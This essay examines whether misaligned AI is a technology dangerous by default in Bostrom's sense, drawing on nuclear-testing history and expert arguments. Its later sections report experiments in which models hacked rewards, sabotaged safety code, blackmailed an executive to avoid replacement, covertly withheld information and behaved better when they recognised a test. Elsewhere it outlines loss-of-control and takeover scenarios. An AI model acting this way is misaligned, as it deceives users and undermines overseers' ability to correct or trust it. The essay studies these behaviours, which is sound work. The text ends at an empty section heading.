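# Misaligned AI as a technology dangerous by default, and the case for halting its development

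## What makes a technology dangerous by default?

A technology is dangerous by default if its ordinary use, by people who mean no harm and take the usual care, would devastate civilization. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes this as one of four ways an invention could ruin the society that makes it. Some people fear that advanced AI could be such a technology, because a system might pursue goals that its developers and users did not intend. If they are right, keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals would not remove the danger, and halting development of the most advanced systems would deserve serious consideration.

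### The urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares human inventiveness to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of gray, such as nuclear weapons, which have killed many people and threatened far more but have not destroyed civilization. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than prudence. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

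Bostrom concedes that researchers often have some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it from the urn. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating invention as a random draw at all. He would have researchers map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. But such a map would help least with dangers that careful study overlooks.

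Loosely put, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if people keep developing technology, they will sooner or later gain capabilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". A person can therefore accept the hypothesis and still expect civilization to survive, because development could stop or the world order could change enough first.

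The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and he describes it by three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly rejects.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
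- Motives vary widely. Many actors follow money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Anarchy in this sense exists among individuals as well as among states. Even well-run states do not prevent every murder.

Bostrom also defines "devastation". An event counts as devastating if it does at least as much damage as killing 15 per cent of the world's people, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold well below human extinction because he wanted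 to know which disasters would be bad enough to justify very intrusive preventive measures, and a disaster could justify them without killing everyone.

He regards the truth of the hypothesis as "an open question", but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Anyone who claims that a particular technology is a black ball has to argue for that separately.

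### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom classifies possible black balls by what causes the devastation. A **Type-1** vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few ill-intentioned people could cause the devastation. His example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and with so many people able to do it, some would have.

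In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have both the ability to cause devastation and an incentive to cause or risk it. During the Cold War, each superpower could strike back after an attack, partly because its enemy could not find all its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first might have survived largely intact, and mutual fear could have pushed either side to fire. Bostrom calls this scenario "safe first strike".

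In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as it really is, and ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

In all these cases, someone has a reason to do the damaging thing and knows, or could know, that it does damage. **Type-0** cases require no such person. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", physicists run an experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

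### Hidden, default, inadvertent

Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as a technology that "carries a hidden risk" such that "the default outcome when it is discovered ...".

The risk is *hidden* in that what Bostrom calls "normally responsible actors" give a new technology ordinary scrutiny and go ahead without seeing how bad the risk is. More study might have revealed the danger. The risk still counts as hidden if the actors know that some risk exists but greatly underestimate it.

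*Default* concerns likelihood. A technology is Type-0 only if devastation is the normal result of people discovering it and using it without exceptional precautions. Any new technology might conceivably cause a terrible accident, but the chance is usually negligible. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world is not dangerous by default.

Bostrom uses *inadvertent* more strictly than in everyday speech, where it means only that nobody wanted the harm. The outcome must also come from "bad luck, not coordination failure". The test is whether the key actors would still have gone ahead if they had been adequately coordinated and had no rival to outrun. If they would have held back, their rivalry caused the disaster and the case is Type-2a. If they would have gone ahead because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the costs, it is Type-0. Bostrom makes the semi-anarchic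 default condition part of his definitions of the other three types, but not of Type-0. That makes sense, since a world government with the same mistaken belief would also have gone ahead.

In note 26, Bostrom also describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. The more destructive and easier to use a technology is, the fewer ill-intentioned people it takes to devastate civilization. "Easy nukes" might take several hundred, each destroying a city, while a pathogen that kills billions after a single release takes one group. In the Type-0 case the number is zero, so the police have no plotters to find.

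### A calculation that held and a calculation that failed

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures unprecedented on Earth. These could conceivably start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans and end all life. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos laboratory, informed his superior and ordered calculations.

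This kind of reaction spreads only if each heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, summarised their work in a 1946 report, whose abstract is partly reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They found that the heated air would always radiate away more energy than the reactions supplied, so the burning would die out. Where the physics was uncertain, they deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, had already confirmed their prediction. Even so, they admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was "highly desirable".

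Nine years after Trinity, a different calculation went wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, under the name Castle Bravo. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, roughly a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion. (Accounts of the prediction differ slightly: Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* has 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* 5 to 6.)

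The bomb's designers misjudged its fuel. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, the isotope they expected to burn. The rest was lithium-7, which they left out of their yield estimate. But neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically, according to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build*. Bostrom writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

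The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, doubts that the designers just ignored the lithium-7. As he understands it, they were unsure whether it would burn well and had already planned a test of lithium-7 alone, from which they expected little. He also thinks the radiological disaster was avoidable whatever the yield. The bomb went off on a coral reef, and coral breaks into particles heavy enough to fall back to earth quickly, while still highly radioactive. A test in 1952 had produced very similar contamination, but the wind carried it out over open sea, and many planners came away believing there had been hardly any. They had evidence of this part of the risk but misjudged it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop a particle collider, attributes the excess yield of a later test, Castle Romeo, to the same assumptions about lithium-7.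 Castle Romeo produced 11 megatons, triple the prediction.

Castle Bravo fell far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. He uses it to show how a competent group can get an important calculation wrong, and remarks that it was lucky this calculation failed and not the one about the atmosphere. He uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for an imaginary history in which the atmosphere could ignite and the physicists overlooked this as easily as they overlooked the lithium-7.

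The comparison is only partly fair. The designers of Castle Bravo made a best estimate of its yield and were off by a factor of two and a half. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to show that ignition could not happen, and they chose assumptions that made it look more likely, so an error of the same size would not necessarily have overturned their conclusion. But a safety margin covers only the kinds of error that people thought of when they set it.

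Bostrom himself points out a flaw in using "Castle Bravissimo" as an example of Type-0. Suppose the physicists had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent and had needed another ten years to settle the matter. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not, and they could have decided to test the bomb rather than risk a German monopoly. If the atmosphere had then ignited, nobody would have intended it, but wartime rivalry would have played a large part, which fits Type-2a. It is uncertain whether they would have taken the gamble. Inside Science quotes the opposite view: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

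### Strangelets

Bostrom takes a cleaner case from particle physics. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter. In his "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy experiment starts a chain reaction that turns ordinary matter into strange matter until nothing is left of the planet. Physicists have examined related fears, such as that an accelerator might create a stable black hole. In Bostrom's scenario, well-meaning people would mistakenly approve the experiment after a safety review, even with no enemy racing to finish it first.

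Bostrom does not expect this to happen. Published analyses find the chance completely negligible, but he questions how far anyone can rely on them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which uses colliders as its test case, argues that a study's one-in-a-billion estimate of catastrophe holds only if its reasoning is sound, and that the chance of a mistake by careful experts may well be much larger than one in a billion. The mistake can be in the theory, in the model that researchers build from it, or in the arithmetic. With Castle Bravo it was in the model. If a collider did destroy the Earth, such a mistake would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

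Coordination problems arise even here. Bostrom notes that officials who fund physics may value scientific curiosity more, and safety less, than the taxpayers whose money they spend, and that nations compete for prestige in big science. A pure Type-0 vulnerability is hard to construct even as a thought experiment, so real technologies will probably combine more than one type of vulnerability.

### Misaligned AI and superintelligence

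Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and it may be very good at achieving them. For example, a telephone company might train an AI program to answer customers' calls and score it on keeping the average call short. The company wants people to get help quickly, but the program can earn a better score by hanging up on anyone with a difficult question. It would be doing what it was scored on, without any malfunction, and nobody would have intended to harm the customers. In misuse, by contrast, a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm.

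Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to planning and persuasion. A telephone company whose program is misaligned will soon hear complaints and can switch the program off, but people might not be able to correct a system that plans better than they do. The gravest worries about misalignment therefore concern superintelligence. Such a system would count as dangerous by default only if responsible developers would build it in good faith, after ordinary checks and without pressure from competitors, a condition that is hard to meet in an industry as competitive as AI.

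## Is misaligned AI that kind of technology?

Misaligned AI could cause a disaster that nobody wanted, so it looks like Type-0. Whether it is depends largely on how big its developers think the risk is and whether they would hold back if their rivals did too. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as Type-2a, because competitors may launch a system they know is unsafe. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, even those who keep it under control. That is closer to Type-1. These views lead to different remedies.

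### The case for Type-0

A company might build an AI system to run its drug research. Its engineers could test the system as carefully as good engineers usually do, find nothing alarming, and let it manage laboratories, money and other computers. If the system's real goal differs slightly from the one they intended, the difference might show only once the system has the means to act on it. If it plans much better than the engineers do, they may be unable to take those means back. This could happen without anyone being malicious, so background checks on the people involved would not prevent it.

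*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a similar path in general terms. A society is in a "state of vulnerability" once an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to escape human control if something triggers it. People may give the system that access, or it may acquire it independently. The trigger could then be misalignment or a malfunction. The *Playbook* expects society to reach this state if AI keeps improving and people give it broad permissions in high-stakes work. Of the pathways it maps from there, only a small minority stay safe for as long as the system is in service. That count doesn't establish that the technology is dangerous by default, because one safe pathway could be more likely than all the dangerous ones together.

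Ordinary checks before release could miss the flaw because it may arise only afterwards. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts dangerous systems by how they became dangerous (on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently, by modifying themselves) and by whether this happened before or after deployment. Systems that people make dangerous by mistake are the closest match to Type-0. The scheme has no category for developers who see the danger and release the system anyway because a competitor is close behind.

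Misaligned AI fits Bostrom's definition only loosely in one respect. He writes of devastation as the default outcome when a technology "is discovered", and in the strangelet scenario the discovery itself causes the disaster. With AI, people would first learn how to build the system and then spend months or years deploying it. In that time they might notice problems and correct them, which the physicists in the strangelet scenario could not do. But they would also come to depend on the system, and Nielsen doubts that they could simply turn it off. He points out that platforms such as Facebook and X are already hard to turn off because they are part of daily life and powerful interests want to keep them.

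### A race to superintelligence

Bostrom's most direct remark about where AI belongs is in note 29 of his paper. He writes that, in unfavourable circumstances, competition could make the leading developer choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He calls this a real-world version of the bomb test in which physicists know of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere.

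Both cases are Type-2a, because rivalry gives the key actors a reason to impose a known risk on everyone else. Fear of Hitler is a reason to test the bomb without first doing ten years of physics, and fear of another developer is a reason to launch an AI early, without first doing years of safety research.

In another note, Bostrom asks why leaders who wanted to wait ten years would not have wanted to wait permanently, which suggests that without a rival they might never have built the bomb. He also mentions an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that this may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for a bomb. If so, the Americans in this story would have risked the planet to beat a rival who was worried about the same danger. AI developers could misjudge each other in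 the same way.

The comparison is imperfect because a single test would show whether that bomb ignited the atmosphere, while AI developers launch a series of systems, each more capable than the last. A safe launch therefore gives only limited assurance about the next one.

In note 29, Bostrom claims only that a race could lead to a disaster with misaligned AI, not that every such disaster would result from a race. A developer with no competitor might still launch a dangerous system because it wrongly thought the system was safe. Elsewhere, Bostrom lists AI, biological weapons and swarms of killer drones among technologies that might give states an incentive to use them destructively. Destructive use of this kind would also be Type-2a, but the devastation would come from a deliberate attack instead of an accident.

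A developer can also have bad incentives without a rival. In note 40, Bostrom describes risk-takers who gain profit or prestige while the whole world bears the risk. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI could fit that description, so even if the race ended, a disaster could still result from bad incentives rather than bad luck.

Some classifications of AI risk do not treat competition as a separate type. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and discusses race dynamics elsewhere, alongside accidents, indifference and collective action problems. This makes it easier to describe a case in which a system is misaligned because its training went wrong, and people released it because they were racing. *TASRA* (2023) sorts most risks by what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. But it reserves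 one type for harm from technology that no single institution was mainly responsible for creating. Bostrom's test is hard to apply to such harm because it depends on what the key actors would have done if they had coordinated. If hundreds of companies each contribute a little to a disaster, his Type-2b, the category of "worse global warming", may fit better.

### Can a publicly debated danger be hidden?

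Type-0 requires a hidden risk, but people have argued publicly about the risk from AI for years. Nielsen collects some of the best-known statements. Sam Altman, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called such talk "preposterous", and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, likened it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

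So people already know about the risk. But Bostrom also counts a risk as hidden if people know of it and greatly underestimate it, and the disagreement among these experts shows how easily that could happen. Suppose the true risk is at least as high as Bengio's figure. A developer who agreed with LeCun could sincerely dismiss every warning and cause a disaster by mistake, which would make the technology Type-0 in his company. It could be Type-2a in another company, whose developer agreed with Altman's early statement and knowingly took the gamble anyway, perhaps because of competition or profit.

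People can also accept the general warning and still be wrong about a particular system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a series of questions to work out how an imaginary development team could come to deploy AI that humanity would not survive. The team might fail to recognise that its system is "prepotent", or roughly, too powerful for people to stop. Or it might recognise this but fail to see that the system is misaligned. Either mistake would fit Type-0, and a team could make it even after reading everything Bengio has written, just as a drug company that knows about side effects can miss one in its own drug. ARCHES has separate branches for voluntary deployment, involuntary deployment, and systems that no one team was primarily responsible for developing.

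Critics of the Type-0 label can reply that years of warnings ought to change what counts as ordinary scrutiny. A company that runs only routine checks on a technology that leading scientists call a threat to humanity is negligent, and it could hardly blame bad luck afterwards. This seems right, and it has the odd consequence that the label fits best while the evidence is confusing enough for careful people to misread. If the evidence became so clear that no informed developer could think the risk was small, AI would be just as dangerous, but the label would fit less well, because anyone who still launched a system would be doing so for some reason other than ignorance.

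### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that launching a system carries a 30 per cent risk of devastating civilization, and that its developers would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent for the benefits.

In one case, called Type-0, the developers believe that the risk is 2 per cent, and they launch because this is below the 5 per cent threshold. An agreement with their competitors would make no difference, because everyone who shared their belief would also think launching worthwhile.

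In another case, Type-2a, they correctly believe that the risk is 30 per cent, and they would wait if they could rely on everyone else to wait. But suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will launch first if they hold back, and that the rival's less careful system carries a 40 per cent risk. Waiting then leaves the world with a risk of 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent, while launching their own system carries a risk of only 30 per cent if it keeps the rival out. They launch a system that they consider six times too dangerous because they believe that doing so makes the world safer.

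Let *b* be the risk developers believe there is, *t* the highest risk they would tolerate and *r* the true risk. A case can be Type-0 only if *b* is below *t* and *t* is below *r*, so underestimating the risk is not enough. For example, developers who would tolerate at most a 5 per cent risk might put a 30 per cent risk at 10 per cent. They would be badly wrong, but they would still hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same. If a race pushes them to launch, the case is Type-2a despite their mistake.

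The hardest case to classify is one in which the race causes the mistake. A company might test its system for two months, find little wrong, and estimate the risk at 2 per cent. With no competitor, it might have tested for two years and found that the risk was 30 per cent. This case is Type-0 if judged by what the company believed at launch, but Type-2a if judged by what it would have believed under better coordination. Bostrom's definition does not specify which belief counts. This mixed case may well be the most realistic, since people who are racing have less time to look for problems and more reason to hope there are none.

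A 30 per cent risk also raises a problem with the word "default". The risk is appalling, but civilization would still most likely survive a single launch. If developers launched five such systems, each with an independent 30 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, so devastation would be the normal result. But the risks might not be independent. If the first system turned out well because its developers had found a sound method, the later ones would probably be safer too. Type-2a avoids this problem because Bostrom is willing to use it for a risk of 1 per cent.

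### Dangerous even if it obeys

Nielsen first worries about a system that does what its user wants. For example, a member of a doomsday cult could ask a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads as fast as measles and is as lethal as Ebola, and to help release it. Developers can train their systems to refuse, but Nielsen does not expect refusals to protect the world for long. Armed forces and many open-source groups will want systems without such limits. Anyone who can retrain a model may also be able to remove the limits. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an existing open model far more helpful in producing pandemic agents.

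In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would give the next such group the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

Nielsen calls a cheap, easy way of ending humanity a "recipe for ruin". In an earlier essay, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Someone who produced a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the sand alight and burn everything in its path. (He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.) The first chemist to try it could destroy the planet by accident, which would be a Type-0 vulnerability. Once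 the inhabitants understood the chemistry, careful chemists would leave it alone, but any malicious person could start the fire, which would be a Type-1 vulnerability. Superintelligence might speed up that kind of understanding in every science at once.

Nielsen objects when readers conclude that he is worried about misuse rather than rogue AI. He thinks both are possible, and that the basic problem is the destructive power itself, whoever or whatever wields it. He also expects people to compete for that power to dominate others, which is closer to Type-2a. So Type-1 covers only part of his argument, though the part that differs most from the usual argument about misalignment.

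Nielsen also argues that work on alignment can make matters worse. Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to make ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. That helped it become a mass product, and its success helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. If he is right, work that makes a Type-0 disaster less likely can also bring a Type-1 disaster closer.

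A commenter on Nielsen's essay replies that rogue AI could kill everyone without inventing a special weapon. People might put AI in charge of ordinary robots and more and more infrastructure. If the systems then colluded, they could cut people off from the things they need to live. The commenter thinks that calling AI itself the dangerous technology in this scenario stretches the vulnerable world hypothesis, which usually concerns things that people can deploy with few resources.

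That is true of Nielsen's version of the hypothesis but not of Bostrom's. In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen acknowledges that Bostrom's version also covers expensive and difficult technologies, and that his own is more extreme. He expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive and therefore not a recipe for ruin, although he thinks cheaper ones would probably follow. A rogue system that only a few companies could afford to build would still fit Bostrom's hypothesis.

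*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, partly supports the commenter. It likens a superintelligence to the Normans, who turned a small base into lasting control over much larger and older societies, which it attributes to better planning, coordination and tools. Its other example, the European division of Africa, supports the commenter less, because the European powers also had superior technology, which is closer to Nielsen's point. The conquerors in both cases were people who could already move about and fight, whereas an AI system would first have to get control of machines or persuade people to act for it.

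Another commenter accepts that superintelligence could be dangerous whether or not it obeys, but argues that the right response depends crucially on whether people can control it. If they can, companies and nations should coordinate its development. If they cannot, pausing development becomes one of the main options. Nielsen's argument is compatible with this. He grants that safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but argues that alignment alone would not make the world safe. The danger he describes therefore adds to the danger from misaligned AI, and does not show that misaligned AI belongs in a different class.

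### Different causes, different remedies

If developers are simply wrong about the risk, showing them the truth should be enough to stop them, but Bostrom regards caution as a weak remedy. With a Type-0 technology, a more careful decisive actor could help, but only if less careful people did not rush in afterwards. Risk assessment lowers the danger only if someone acts on the result. Stronger government would not reliably correct the mistake either because, as Bostrom observes, world leaders with great powers of surveillance might become either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind.

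In a race, the developers may already know that the technology is dangerous. They need a binding agreement that lets each of them stop without letting someone else take the lead. Tighter control within one country would not be enough, because its government may be among those racing. Friendlier relations would help. Bostrom remarks that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

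If the danger comes from malicious users, the aim is to keep the technology away from them. This is easiest at the beginning, when the technology requires specialised equipment and authorities can screen the few people who have access to it. Nielsen expects the first superintelligence to be very expensive, so AI might go through such a period. Screening would become less useful as costs fell.

A successful remedy can also turn one type of problem into another. If researchers convinced the developers in the worked example that the risk was 30 per cent and not 2, those developers would no longer be making a mistake. But if they were also racing, they might launch anyway, which would move the case from Type-0 to Type-2a. An agreement would still be necessary, but better knowledge of the risk would make it easier to justify.

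| Type | Why the disaster happens | Main remedy | Where the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | Developers think the system is safe enough, and are wrong | Better knowledge and more caution | Less careful developers follow |
| Type-2a | Developers know the risk but have an incentive to go ahead | Binding coordination | Someone refuses to join, or cheats |
| Type-1 | A few malicious people get a powerful system | Control of access | The system becomes cheap and widespread |

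## How strong is the evidence that advanced AI would be misaligned by default?

The developers in the worked example launched a dangerous system because they estimated the risk at 2 per cent when it was actually 30 per cent. For real AI, nobody knows the true risk, and expert estimates range from almost zero to near certainty.

To say that advanced AI would be misaligned by default means that developers using roughly today's methods and taking normal care would probably produce a misaligned system. It does not mean that misalignment is certain or that better methods could not prevent it. Similarly, a suspension bridge built by amateurs would collapse by default, although a few such bridges might stand and engineers know how to build better ones.

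It also matters how badly a system is misaligned. Chatbots flatter users and confidently state falsehoods, which their developers do not want, so they are already slightly misaligned. A disaster on Bostrom's scale would require a system whose goals conflict with people's survival or their control over their future, and which is capable enough to achieve those goals. Small faults are easy to find, but researchers disagree about how strongly they indicate large ones.

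### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known case for misalignment by default is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. Their reasoning has four steps:

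1. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, so developers do not directly choose the goals behind that behaviour.
2. Goals that led to good behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour once the system has more ability and more options.
3. Whatever a system wants, it can usually get more of it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off.
4. If a system is able to overpower humanity, people may get no second attempt after the first serious failure.

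Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside a model until its answers score well, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. Many different goals could lead to the same score. For example, a program that answers calls might have the goal of helping callers or of getting good ratings from them. As long as helpful answers get good ratings, both goals produce the same behaviour, so developers who look only at behaviour cannot tell which one the program has.

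Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this picture overlooks what models first learn from human writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that a model picks up a range of humanlike motives and characters from that vast body of text, and that later training mostly selects among them. A model that has learned to be helpful would then be more likely to resemble a helpful person than a machine pursuing one strange goal. Amodei does not claim that humanlike models are therefore safe, since some humanlike characters are dangerous too. He also has a financial interest in the answer, because his company sells such models. His argument may weaken if developers rely more on training by trial and error and less on human writing.

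Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to show how far goals can drift. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but led them to eat badly once they had invented fast food and Oreos. A small gap between what evolution favoured and what people wanted became a big one when technology gave them more options. The economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases their book and lists other tastes that would have been very hard to predict, such as those for ice cream and sex with contraception.

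In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill finds the comparison with evolution weak because evolution has no foresight, whereas developers can watch a model in thousands of situations, notice where it goes wrong and retrain it. He also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate misalignment with catastrophic misalignment. People who eat too much ice cream still look after their children, and a system could likewise depart from its developers' intentions without wanting to take over the world. Hanson's title hints at another objection, that if any change of circumstances makes a mind's wants unpredictable, people should be just as afraid of their own descendants.

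These replies show that drift need not be large and that developers have tools evolution lacked. But developers cannot safely test a system in the situation that matters most, where it really could overpower everyone.

Philosophers call the idea behind the third step instrumental convergence. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to design bridges could both achieve more with more computers, and nothing if someone turned them off. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test this idea, asking which choices a rational agent with random desires would tend to make. He finds that it would tend to keep its present desires, leave less to chance and give itself more choices later on. But he finds no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and he concludes that the biases he did find support a prediction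 of catastrophe only weakly.

Companies do not choose goals at random, however. They want systems that can run a business or a research programme for months, and money and computers help with almost any such project. Instrumental convergence is therefore more plausible for the systems companies want to build than for a mind with random goals. Whether such a system would resist correction depends on how much its training has taught it to accept correction, a factor that Gallow's calculation does not include.

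For the last step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can't reach after launch. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that the argument relies on a sudden leap in ability that the book does little to defend. If systems improve gradually, engineers can learn from the failures of slightly weaker ones, and other AI systems can help contain a rogue one. Gradual improvement would help, but there would still be a first system, or group of systems, that could win a conflict with humanity, and a method that worked on weaker systems might fail there.

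Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments. That is a fair criticism of the certainty in their title, but a claim that the risk is high needs less support. How much less depends on how likely each step is. If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a chance of 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. At 95 per cent per step, the chance is about 81 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is about 6 per cent. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different conclusions.

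### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

Experiments can test the first two steps more easily than the last two. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

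In a control experiment, the code was the same but the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, and the effect disappeared. The original model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, and had applied it to everything else. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because nobody who looked only at the code would have predicted the effect. It also supports Amodei, because the new behaviour followed a recognisably human character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that the damage was easy to repair with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

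Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad training examples. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a method closer to how companies really train models. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by making a faulty program appear to pass its tests. They gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks they knew it could cheat on, taken from Anthropic's own training.

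As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. One of the best remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, presumably because cheating no longer implied that it was a bad assistant.

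*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and found compromising information about him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use, so these figures do not estimate how often models do this in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in a situation it had probably not covered.

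OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train this kind of behaviour away (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult rules against secretive behaviour before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

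Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are sceptical of how researchers interpret many such results. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare research on scheming AI to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who wanted to find language in apes relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into them. Summerfield and colleagues ask for clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want". The study by Betley and colleagues meets that standard better than most, since its controls rule out the simplest explanation. The office scenario meets it less well, because a model trained on many thrillers may just be continuing a familiar plot. Even so, a model doing that with access to real email could still harm the executive.

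### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

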